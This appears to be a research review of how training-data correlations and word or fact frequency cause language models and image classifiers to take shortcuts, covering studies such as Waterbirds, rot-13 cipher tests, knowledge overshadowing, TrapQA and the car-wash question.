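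$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{cue}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

When *r* is 1/16, the cue's weight is at least 0.5. Reversing the cue changes the score by twice that weight, or at least 1, which is enough to eliminate a margin of 1. As the difficulty of fitting the exceptions approaches that of fitting the whole set, *r* approaches 1 and the cue's weight falls to zero.

The cue can be hard to notice. In another test, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs, most with a blue tint and a few with a green one. The tint was unrelated to the animal, but accuracy fell by about 20 points or more when every test picture was green. The researchers traced the drop to a faint correlation between the animal and the difference between two colour channels, which can't be found by counting how many pictures of each animal are blue.

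In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) varied the size of models trained with examples weighted so that each group counted equally. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a small model that could not fit all its training data. Models large enough to fit all of it had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. On celebrity portraits labelled by hair colour, where blond men were the rare group, worst-group error rose from 25.6% for the smallest model to over 60% for large ones. Average error fell with model size on both datasets.

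Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend towards solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. In one of their simulations, each of 3,000 examples had a cue and a true feature. The cue had almost no noise but was wrong for 10% of the examples, while the true feature was much noisier. A model using the cue has to memorise 300 exceptions. The best model using only the true feature would misclassify about 16% of the examples and have to memorise about 480. When they made the groups equal in size, using the cue would have required memorising 1,500 examples, and larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones on the worst group.

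In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute models' reliance on such cues to the loss function. They trained a linear model with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples, so it had fewer parameters than examples. One input always gave the answer. Another, the cue, matched the answer 90% of the time and had values ten times as large. The rest were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but less than 40% on new examples in which the cue was usually wrong. More training would probably not have helped, since the training loss was already about a billionth.

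The true feature needs a weight of 1 to produce a margin of 1, but the larger cue needs only 0.1. The model can then use the noise inputs to fit the exceptions, because there are enough of these inputs to raise the scores of a few examples without changing the others much. Puli and colleagues proved that, when exceptions are few and the cue is large enough, the max-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the true feature. The noise inputs don't help with new exceptions, and the model got only about 30% of them right.

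These explanations conflict less over model size than they seem to. Sagawa and colleagues' small models did well only when the groups were reweighted. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size, which is consistent with the failure of Puli's small model. But Sagawa and colleagues' memorisation argument, unlike the other two explanations, depends on the true feature being noisier than the cue.

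The disagreement about training time matters more. In Nagarajan's two-input case, the max-margin solution ignores the cue, so the problem is unfinished training. Puli's max-margin solution uses the cue, so the remedy has to change the training objective. Puli's team proved that, in their setting, a model giving every example the same margin would use only the true feature. Waterbirds probably involves both problems, because longer training raised worst-group accuracy from 6.7% to only 60.0%, even after the network had fitted all the training data. Nagarajan's team also concluded that no single mechanism explains all such failures.

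### Shortcuts in language

Text contains the same kind of cue. In sentence inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues reported in 2018 that words such as "nobody" and "never" were strongly associated with contradiction in the training data because of how paid workers wrote the sentences. In the study that introduced Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on 206,175 sentence pairs. Only 1,521 of those pairs contained such a word and had one sentence that followed from the other. The model's accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% in the group where it did worst.

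Sentence structure can also become a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples linking pairs of names, such as a place and its country. Each subject area had its own sentence structure, and the wording stated only that the two names were related. When the researchers put pairs from one area into another area's structure, accuracy fell from 93% to 42% for the 1-billion-parameter model and from 94% to 40% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so greater size did not help.

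When the researchers kept the familiar structure but replaced key words with their opposites, the largest model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. With random words in the same structure, it did so only 13% of the time, so grammar alone was not enough. Results on existing instruction data were less uniform. In a tweet sentiment test that replaced the original wording with synonyms, changing the structure reduced OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 85% to 48% but left Llama 4 Maverick's at 33%.

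### False statements from accidental correlations

A correlation in the training text can lead a language model to invent facts. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) generated profiles of 20,000 fictional people, each with six attributes such as birth city and employer. A person's surname determined the associated attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. They trained small language models on 50 different descriptions of each of 10,000 of these people, then asked the models about people not in the training data.

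As the link between surname and attribute (ρ) grew stronger, the models more often gave unknown people the attribute that went with their surname. Methods for detecting invented answers, some based on the model's confidence and others on its internal activity, worked much worse at a ρ of 0.9 than at zero. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unknown people also became less effective. They refused less often on unknown people and more often on people they had learned about. Models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Linking an attribute to the wording of the question instead of the surname caused similar failures.

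When ρ is 0.9, a guess from the surname would usually be right for a new person from the same population. It counts as an error only if the model is judged on what it has learned about that person. Using a simplified mathematical model, Wang and colleagues proved that systems which generalise well become confident wherever a correlation is strong, including on examples they have never learned. A system that only memorised its examples would be easy to check but useless on new ones.

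Four full-sized models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3, were also tested for the effect. Each answered the factual questions in SimpleQA ten times. Association was measured by counting the Wikipedia articles that mentioned the things in both the question and the answer, then dividing by the number that mentioned the things in either. When this overlap was higher, the models rated themselves as more confident and repeated the same answer more often, even when it was wrong. For the two smaller models, most detection methods were barely better than chance in the 20% of cases with the most overlap. This evidence is weaker than that from the surname experiment, because nobody varied the overlap while keeping the questions the same.

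When asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The overlap with "computer scientist" was 0.0785 for the wrong answer and 0.0099 for the right one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the link with the profession overrode the fact about the individual. But Adve's name also overlaps more with the wrong answer (0.0006 against 0.0002), so the profession may not be the only cause.

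Sensitivity to an irrelevant detail does not prove that a model learned a correlation in training. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) changed details of physics problems that could not affect the answer, such as the floor area of a laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. In half of the 140 sets of problems, at least one change cut Qwen2.5-7B's probability of answering correctly by roughly 40% or more. The largest effects came from irrelevant numbers close to the correct answer, which suggests confusion between numbers in the prompt more than an association learned from frequent pairings.

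## How the frequency of a fact or phrase in training text affects a language model

Language models make more mistakes when the right answer is an unusual piece of text, even if a simple procedure would find it. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could decode messages in rot-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one.

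The likely messages came from a news site, for example "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" To get unlikely messages, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", the researchers replaced some of the words with less expected ones of the same length, then shuffled the result. Moving each letter back 13 places decodes both kinds of message equally well. In a separate test, GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of the words, so its failures were not caused by not knowing which letters the words contained.

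McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from Bayes' rule. A model that looks for the most probable output given an input is in effect maximising

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The second factor is the prior of the output, which is how likely that text is in general. The prior should not matter for a cipher, because only one message fits the input and the first factor is zero for all others. But a trained model estimates the first factor imperfectly and gives wrong messages some probability. Suppose it estimates that the right message is three times as likely as a wrong one to produce the coded text, but the wrong message is ten times as common. The odds of the right message against the wrong one are then 3 to 10, so the model chooses the wrong one.

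The errors are the kind this account predicts. Given a message encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of the correct "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

### Frequent tasks, answers and inputs

McCoy and colleagues separated three effects. The cipher result is an effect of output probability, which also appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap in counting. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29. The number 30 is more common in text than 29. A model that tended to answer "30" for any list of about that length would produce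 the same pattern, so the 97% is poor evidence that GPT-4 could count.

Task probability is how often a task appears in the training text. Rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers. It is over 100 times as common in web text as a shift of 12, although the two are equally hard to decode. GPT-4 did much better on common shifts than on rare ones. It also did better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which has no special use.

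Input probability mattered less than output probability. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones, and the older GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. McCoy and colleagues had expected this asymmetry, because a rare input lowers accuracy only if the model needed practice with that particular text, whereas the prior probability of the output affects the model's answer whenever the model is unsure.

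Wording can still matter a good deal. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, had a language model rewrite school maths problems in more common and less common words, and kept about 740 pairs that three annotators agreed had the same meaning. DeepSeek-V3 solved 71.5% of the problems in common words and 63.6% in uncommon ones, and Llama 3.3 70B solved 88.8% and 80.5%. But the instructions for the uncommon versions also asked for more complex words, so the test does not isolate the effect of word frequency. Those versions may have been harder to read.

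### Reasoning models and coding agents

GPT-4 answered these questions without working through them first. Later models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can apply the procedure one letter at a time. The same researchers repeated several of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first such model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Overall, o1 did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

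Accuracy alone can hide the effect of task frequency. At first, o1 scored about the same on common and rare versions of each task, but many of those scores were close to 100%, which left little room for a difference. The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting alphabetically than in reverse. When the hidden messages were unlikely, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 than a shift of 12. It also wrote longer reasoning for some rare tasks that it got right. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letter of each word with 100% accuracy and from the second letter with 99.9% accuracy, but using the second letter took far more reasoning.

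Later cipher tests with other designs have had similar results. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o's best score with a shift of 12 was 36% on natural text and 20% on random text. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes earlier work by Prabhakar and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on the familiar shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse on the rest. The size of the shift can't explain this, because the models did worse on a shift of 2 than on 1 or 3. *Strategy-Induct* also tests a method of generating better task instructions, which helped most on the less common shifts.

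*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested newer models on the same 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and in five obscure ones. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript. In the obscure languages, no model solved more than about 11%, even with five attempts and error messages. In the rarest languages, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's programs failed before they could run, while in the less rare ones they more often ran but did the wrong thing.

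However, these languages are also hard by design. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks. The effect of rarity is easier to judge when models work as agents that can edit files and run code as often as they like. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six agents on the same problems in four of the languages. The table compares the scores of two of these agents with the best score any model reached without such tools.

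| Language | GitHub projects tagged with it | Best score without agent tools | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent | GPT-5.4 as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6% | 15% | 99% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11% | 80% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 3% | 70% | 100% |

Brainfuck is the most common of the four languages in training text, but it was the hardest for both agents in the table. Once a model can test its own code, the difficulty of the language therefore seems to matter more than how often the model has seen it.

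The strongest agents also avoided writing the unfamiliar language directly. They wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, which turned a rare task into a common one. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved problems to 29, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Part of that drop comes from how easy it is to make a mistake in a long Brainfuck program. Still, the agents' results support a 2024 suggestion by McCoy and colleagues that running code might help models overcome their sensitivity to probability.

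### Neurons that adjust for word frequency

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) also looked for the prior inside a model, in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They studied Pythia 410M, a small open model whose training text is public, so they could count how often each token occurs in it. The less certain the model was about the next token, the closer its probabilities came to these overall frequencies. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, as it was with the blurred scans.

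Part of the adjustment comes from individual neurons, the small units that make up each layer of the network. To find them, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activity and measured how the output changed. They then repeated the measurement while cancelling any change along one particular direction, which gives each token *i* the value

$$v_i = \log p_i - \text{average of } \log p$$

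where *p* is a token's overall frequency. For a few neurons, this cancelled much of the effect. These neurons, which the researchers named token frequency neurons, raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. That is the same log p(y) term that gives common classes their head start in a classifier, but here the model can turn it up or down from one word to the next.

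When the neuron that Stolfo and colleagues examined most closely is more active, the model's output moves towards the overall token frequencies. Unexpectedly, the neuron does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. For example, if a word makes up 5% of all text but the model gives it a probability of 8%, moving towards the overall frequency means lowering that probability. They infer that the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies, which is a form of bias amplification, and that this neuron partly corrects it. The correction makes the model less confident, so its predictions get slightly worse where it was right and better where it was wrong.

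The inference about over-prediction comes from one neuron in a small model, although the researchers found neurons of the same type in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. They did not link these neurons to errors like those in the cipher task.

### Rare words and rare facts

A developer's choice of vocabulary, the list of tokens a model can read and write, affects how well the model learns rare words. Any word not on the list has to be built from pieces. Chung and Kim (2025), in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training*, trained the same small model with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. The 2,500 most frequent words cover about three quarters of the text, and nearly all of them already had their own token in the smallest vocabulary. Enlarging the vocabulary therefore mostly added rare tokens and made the frequency imbalance worse.

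The average loss on the 2,500 common words was about 0.1 lower with the largest vocabulary than with the smallest. On the 20,000 rarest words, it rose from 11.2 to 13.4, which means the model gave those words about a ninth of the probability it had given them before. A likely reason is that the model can use what it has learned about common pieces to predict a rare word built from them, but has to learn a rare word with its own token from a handful of examples. The overall loss still fell, from 3.18 to 3.14, because the common words contribute most of it. A developer who looked only at the overall loss would choose the largest vocabulary and miss the higher loss on rare words.

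Language models also tend to be more accurate about facts that appear often in their training text. In 2022, Razeghi and colleagues found that language models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that were common in their pretraining text. Kandpal and colleagues found that models answered trivia questions correctly more often when more pretraining documents mentioned both the question's subject and its answer. Those models are now several generations old. Comparing questions within a finished model also can't rule out that frequent facts are easier for other reasons.

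More recent work controls the training data directly. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models of up to 3.36 billion parameters from scratch on different collections of text, keeping the rest of the training the same. They compared each collection with each benchmark, a standard set of test questions, using

$$-\sum_w Q(w)\log_2 P(w)$$

where Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word *w*, and P(w) is its share of the training text. The result, in bits, is high when words that matter for the test are rare in training. Almost every word in the benchmarks occurred in every collection, so the collections differed in how common the words were. For the largest models, this one number correctly ranked three collections by the accuracy they led to on all eight benchmarks shown.

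Text collections differ in many other ways, so the researchers also varied the match within a single collection. They ranked the documents in the web collection DCLM by how well their words matched seven benchmarks, then trained models for the same amount on the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of them. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit improvement in the match, but accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend.

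This establishes that the choice of text caused the gain, but not that word frequency alone did, because documents that share a benchmark's words probably share its subject matter too. The study also measures performance on whole benchmarks, not individual facts, so it extends the older work on the long tail but does not fully replace it.

### Knowledge overshadowing

A model can also fail to give a fact because a similar fact is much more common in its training text. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that, when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, names Kim Jong Un. The word "singer" should have ruled him out, but the rest of the prompt is so strongly linked to him that the model behaves as if the word were missing.

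To study this, Zhang and colleagues divide each prompt into a part that many training statements share and a part that distinguishes them. One of their training sets has five statements about different events in Dubai and one about an event in Istanbul. Each statement begins with the same question about where the event happened, then describes the event and names the place. The question is the shared part, and the description is the distinguishing part. Overshadowing occurs when the model answers "Dubai" for the event in Istanbul. All the training statements are true within this invented world, so the error cannot come from false data.

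The main variable is the ratio of common to rare statements,

$$P = \frac{m}{n}$$

where *m* statements have the common answer and *n* have the rare one. In the Dubai example P is 5. The sets that the researchers describe contain one rare statement each, so P rises because the common statements multiply while the rare one stays as frequent as before. This is what separates overshadowing from the ordinary long tail. A fact may appear often enough to be learned and still lose to a competitor that appears more often.

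They also measure the effect as a ratio, R. This is how often the model gives the common answer to a rare prompt, where it is wrong, divided by how often it gives that answer to a common prompt, where it is right. R is 0 if the model never makes the error and 1 if it gives the common answer equally often to both kinds of prompt, which means that the distinguishing part of the prompt has no effect on how often it gives that answer.

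Real text expresses the same fact in too many ways to count reliably, so the researchers built statements out of random tokens. They trained models on sets with ratios of 2:1, 5:1, 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1, with 100 different sets for each ratio, until the models stopped improving. The results fitted

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where α and P_c are constants estimated from the data. P_c is the ratio at which the predicted error reaches zero, and α sets how fast it grows from there. Because of the logarithm, what counts is the factor by which P grows. Going from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as much to R as going from 10:1 to 50:1, although the first step takes 8 more common statements for each rare one and the second takes 40. Most of the damage is therefore done at fairly mild ratios. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since the logarithm grows forever and an error rate cannot.

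R grew in the same way as the whole prompt became longer relative to the part that distinguishes it. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", one of the seven tokens distinguishes the prompt, so this ratio is 7. In an informal example, GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive when asked about a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box. It answered 50% when a longer description of the thought experiment surrounded the word "dead".

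The law held up fairly well outside the artificial data. Zhang and colleagues used the curves from the random tokens to predict error rates in models that they fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English, including places, dates and simple logic. On average, the predictions were off by 8% of the actual error rate. They also designed CoDA, a method for reducing the errors as the model writes its answer.

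There is less evidence from ordinary pretraining. The researchers asked the original OLMo a few questions and counted the relevant mentions in its public training text. When asked who was not a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, the model answered Albert Einstein. The text contained 11,365 affirmative mentions and 7,265 negated ones, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1, so frequency is probably not the only reason the model ignored "not". A few striking examples also cannot show how common such errors are.

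Zhang and colleagues explain the law as excessive generalisation. As the number of common statements grows, the model learns a rule that fits them better, and it extends that rule to the exception. They support this with a mathematical limit on the model's error for new common statements, which tightens as *m* grows. The limit doesn't directly apply to the rare statement, so it supports the explanation but doesn't derive the law.

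### Whether larger models help

R also rose with the logarithm of model size, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, so larger models overshadowed more. This seems to contradict other studies. Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models recalled rare facts better, and Lu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Oh and colleagues in which larger models predicted rare words better. Chung and Kim also found that a larger model predicted rare words better. With the smallest vocabulary and the same amount of text, the loss on the rarest words was 11.2 for a model with 85 million parameters and 9.7 for one with 450 million, so the larger model gave those words over four times the probability.

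The two findings can both be true because R counts only one kind of mistake, giving the common answer to a rare prompt. Larger models may make this plausible mistake where smaller ones make random errors. Suppose a small model answers rare prompts correctly 20% of the time, gives the common answer 20% of the time and produces something unrelated otherwise. If it gets half of the common prompts right, its R is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Suppose a large model gets every common prompt right, and gives the right answer to half of the rare prompts and the common answer to the rest. Its R is 0.5, which is worse, but it recalls the rare fact 50% of the time instead of 20%.

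The studies also cover different facts. Most rare facts do not compete with a nearly identical but more common fact, so a larger model's better memory should help it recall them. The results would conflict only if larger models recalled fewer of the rare facts that do have such a competitor, and R alone does not show whether they do.

The size result is also the hardest part of the law to extend to current models. Zhang and colleagues compared sizes partly across model families, which differ in more than size, and trained the models on at most about 20 million tokens, whereas OLMo's training text has three trillion. A network with billions of parameters may generalise quite differently when trained on so little text than when trained at full scale. The effect of the ratio P is better supported, because the researchers varied P while holding the model fixed.

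## When a familiar association overrides the evidence in a prompt or picture

Language models sometimes give a familiar answer even when they know, or the prompt states, a fact that rules it out. To distinguish this failure from ignorance, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a set of test questions called TrapQA. In one part, Scientist QA, each question names two scientists and gives a description that fits both, followed by a fact that fits only one. For example, one question names Edward Witten and Albert Einstein and describes someone who worked in theoretical physics, held a particular lectureship and was a foreign member of the Royal Society. It adds that this person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the answer is Witten.

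This resembles knowledge overshadowing, in which a common fact displaces a similar but rarer one. TrapQA differs by also testing separately whether the model knows the deciding facts.

### The key and task model

Hu and colleagues explain these errors with a simplified account of how a model gets from a prompt to an answer. The model first identifies a key, which is a feature of the prompt that suggests what kind of question it is. It then retrieves a task, the relation or line of reasoning that it applies to that key. If *z* is the prompt, *k* a key, *t* a task and *y* an answer, the probability of the answer is a weighted average over all the pairs of key and task:

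$$P(y \mid z) = \sum_{k,t} P(k,t \mid z)\,P(y \mid z;k,t)$$

Each pair also has a prior, π(k, t), which comes from the training text. It is the key's share of all the keys in the text, multiplied by how often that task accompanies the key. Now suppose two pairs compete. One leads to the right answer, and the other is a shortcut that leads to a wrong one. If π is a pair's prior and *a* is the probability that the pair produces its own answer, Hu and colleagues' theorem gives the approximate odds of the wrong answer against the right one:

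$$\text{odds of the wrong answer} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_{\text{shortcut}}}{\pi_{\text{right}}} \times \frac{a_{\text{shortcut}}}{a_{\text{right}}}$$

The first fraction on the right is how many times as common the shortcut pair is in training as the right pair. The second compares how reliably each pair leads to its answer. If the shortcut key is five times as common as the right key, and its task accompanies it twice as often, the first fraction is 10. If both pairs lead to their answers equally reliably, the odds are about 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer.

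This looks like the odds form of Bayes' rule, O = Q × R, without the likelihood ratio R, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one answer. The theorem assumes that the prompt does not change the relative odds of the two candidates, which amounts to setting R to 1. It also defines the shortcut as the more common pair and assumes that this pair leads to its answer at least as reliably as the right pair does. Under those assumptions, the wrong answer must be more likely. The theorem therefore describes a model that has already failed to use the deciding fact, but does not explain why.

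Hu and colleagues say that the assumption suits candidates that rarely appear together in the training text. A model that has often seen two candidates together may have learned to tell them apart. Scientist QA is therefore an awkward test of the theorem, because the scientists it pairs have very similar profiles and are probably often mentioned together.

A looser version in the paper's appendix takes the prompt into account. It assumes that the evidence can multiply or divide the weight of each pair by at most *B*. The odds of the shortcut are then at least the ratio of the priors divided by *B*². If the shortcut is 50 times as common and *B* is 5, the odds are at least 2 to 1 in its favour. If *B* is 10, they are at least 1 to 2, which no longer guarantees an error. This version is more plausible because its only claim is that familiarity wins when it outweighs the evidence. But Hu and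 colleagues did not measure *B*, or how often any of these associations appear in the models' training text.

### Errors on facts the model knows

The researchers compared 9,090 Wikipedia profiles with the names removed to find scientists who are easy to confuse. They had Gemini write a question for each of the most similar pairs and kept 2,925 of them. They also asked each model two yes-or-no questions in separate conversations, such as whether Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Witten did.

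| Model and release year | Reasoning setting | Errors on all questions | Errors when both facts were known | Share of errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | low | 23.90% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | high | 6.22% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | off | 37.23% | 34.46% | 55.10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) | on | 10.56% | 6.04% | 45.31% |
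| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | low | 2.50% | 2.01% | 78.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | high | 3.15% | 2.59% | 80.43% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | low | 11.76% | 7.91% | 57.56% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | high | 10.26% | 6.25% | 53.00% |

The errors nearly disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles. The highest error rate was 3.38%, and six of the eight settings had no errors. The models can evidently compare two people when given the facts, so the difficulty lies in recalling the deciding fact and applying it.

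In six of the eight settings, more than half of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both yes-or-no questions correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. GPT-5.2 at its high setting got exactly one of the two right for 12% of the questions, so it was probably guessing at some facts, sometimes correctly. Luck is unlikely to explain the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got both right for at least 97% of the questions at either setting.

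These error rates also count against the theorem's strict assumption that a model takes nothing from the deciding fact. Such a model would do no better than its prior allows, and the design does not make the right scientist the more familiar one. Models that are right 63% to 97% of the time must usually be using the prompt, so the strict assumption can describe only their failures.

In all eight settings, errors were less common when the wrong candidate was the more famous scientist. This is evidence against the simplest frequency explanation, that models pick the more famous person. Hu and colleagues scored fame from the length, views and external links of each person's Wikipedia page, and the wrong candidate was more famous in 61.30% of the questions. For GPT-5.2 at its high setting, the error rate was 8.20% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 13.52% otherwise. For Claude Sonnet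 4.6 at its low setting, the rates were 17.40% and 34.19%.

A likely reason is that models have learned more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out. Another result supports this. When a model had learned only one of the two facts, it made more errors if it lacked the one that rules out the wrong candidate. GPT-5.2 at its high setting had an error rate of 46% when it lacked that fact and 32% when it lacked the fact about the right candidate. Frequency can therefore help as well as harm, because models also learn more facts about people whose names appear often in training text.

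Hu and colleagues suggest that the harmful associations are narrower, linking a person to a particular university, award or office. All eight settings missed the same ten questions, five of which depended on where someone had studied or worked. This fits their suggestion, but ten questions is a small sample, and a wrong answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

More reasoning greatly reduced the errors of Claude and DeepSeek, barely helped GPT-5.2 and made Gemini slightly worse. Gemini's error rate may be low partly because it was used to write the questions.

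The other part of TrapQA has 500 questions about everyday decisions, and each prompt contains the constraint that decides the answer. In one, payroll scans toll receipts, the toll agency needs the original receipt for a refund, and the user asks what to give payroll. The correct answer is a copy, but a model chose the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro made errors on 3.6% of these questions, GPT-5.2 on 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning on 36.4%.

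### The car-wash question

The tempting answer is wrong in all of these everyday questions, so a model could score well by avoiding tempting answers, without working out whether the constraint applies. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem using a question that spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car must be there. All four chat assistants in the original post said to walk, and in a follow-up test by the company Opper AI, only 5 of 53 models answered correctly every time.

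Hu and colleagues use the same question as an example of choosing the wrong key. Short distances usually go with walking, so "50 metres" outweighs "car wash". To see how the two combine, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They tested seven open models released in 2025 and 2026, whose exact probabilities they could read, and calculated

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive})$$

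This score is the logarithm of the odds of walking, so a positive score means that the model is more likely than not to choose walking. They also calculated the score for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. If the models had accounted for the fact that the car must be at the car wash, the car-wash score would have stayed below zero at every distance.

Instead, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee curve in all seven models, but was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. The need for the car worked like a fixed amount of evidence against walking, which the model added to a preference based on distance. For Qwen3-14B (2025), the score at 10 metres was 17.8 for coffee and 11.8 for the car wash. Needing the car cut the odds in favour of walking about 400-fold, from roughly 54 million to 1 down to about 130,000 to 1. The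 six models that failed did not start to prefer driving until the distance reached somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

In the sweep, the errand changes the odds in every model, but often by too little. This result fits the looser version of Hu and colleagues' theorem better than the strict form.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B (2025), correctly answered "drive" at every distance, but because its preference for walking was weak to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, it gave walking only 71% of the probability it divided between the two words. The car-wash errand lowered this to 11%, which was the usual reduction but enough to produce the right answer. When Li and colleagues put a broader set of 142 questions with hidden constraints to 14 models, GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest accuracy, at 70.6%.

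These scores measure the answer a model would give immediately, because the researchers fixed the point at which it had to say "walk" or "drive". In the broader set, models could write freely, but the car-wash type of question was still the hardest for 12 of the 14. Average accuracy was 61.5% when an object had to be at the destination, compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds of constraint, such as a shop being closed. Distance and other tempting cues affected accuracy here too, which rose from 70% with a strong cue to 84% with a weak one across 19 scenarios with three versions each.

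### Testing with and without the constraint

Li and colleagues used paired scenarios to test whether a right answer depends on the constraint. One version contains the constraint, and the other removes it with a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp" so that the object is light enough to carry. For the car wash, the second version might be a trip to buy a gift card there, for which walking is fine. They drafted 141 pairs with a language model's help and kept 100. At least four of five human raters agreed on the right action for each version of the pairs they kept.

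They then measured how often a model chose the action that the constraint calls for, such as driving. If p_A is how often it did so when the constraint applied, and p_R is how often it did so when the constraint was absent, its selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A perfect model has an S of 1. A model that always answers "drive" has a p_A of 1 and a p_R of 1, so its S is 0. A model that always answers "walk" also has an S of 0.

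| | Released | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures, so it can differ slightly from the other two.)

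Ordinary accuracy on hidden-constraint questions is just p_A. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on this measure, and the human raters scored 96%. But Opus also drove, or did the equivalent, in 18% of the cases where it didn't need to, compared with 10% for the raters. Its S is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, which is lower than theirs. GPT-5.4 missed the constraint 8% of the time and applied it needlessly 31% of the time, so its S is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

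The distortion has a simple formula. Accuracy averaged over both versions is (1 + S)/2, and ordinary accuracy exceeds it by

$$p_A - \frac{1+S}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\,p_R - (1 - p_A)\,\right]$$

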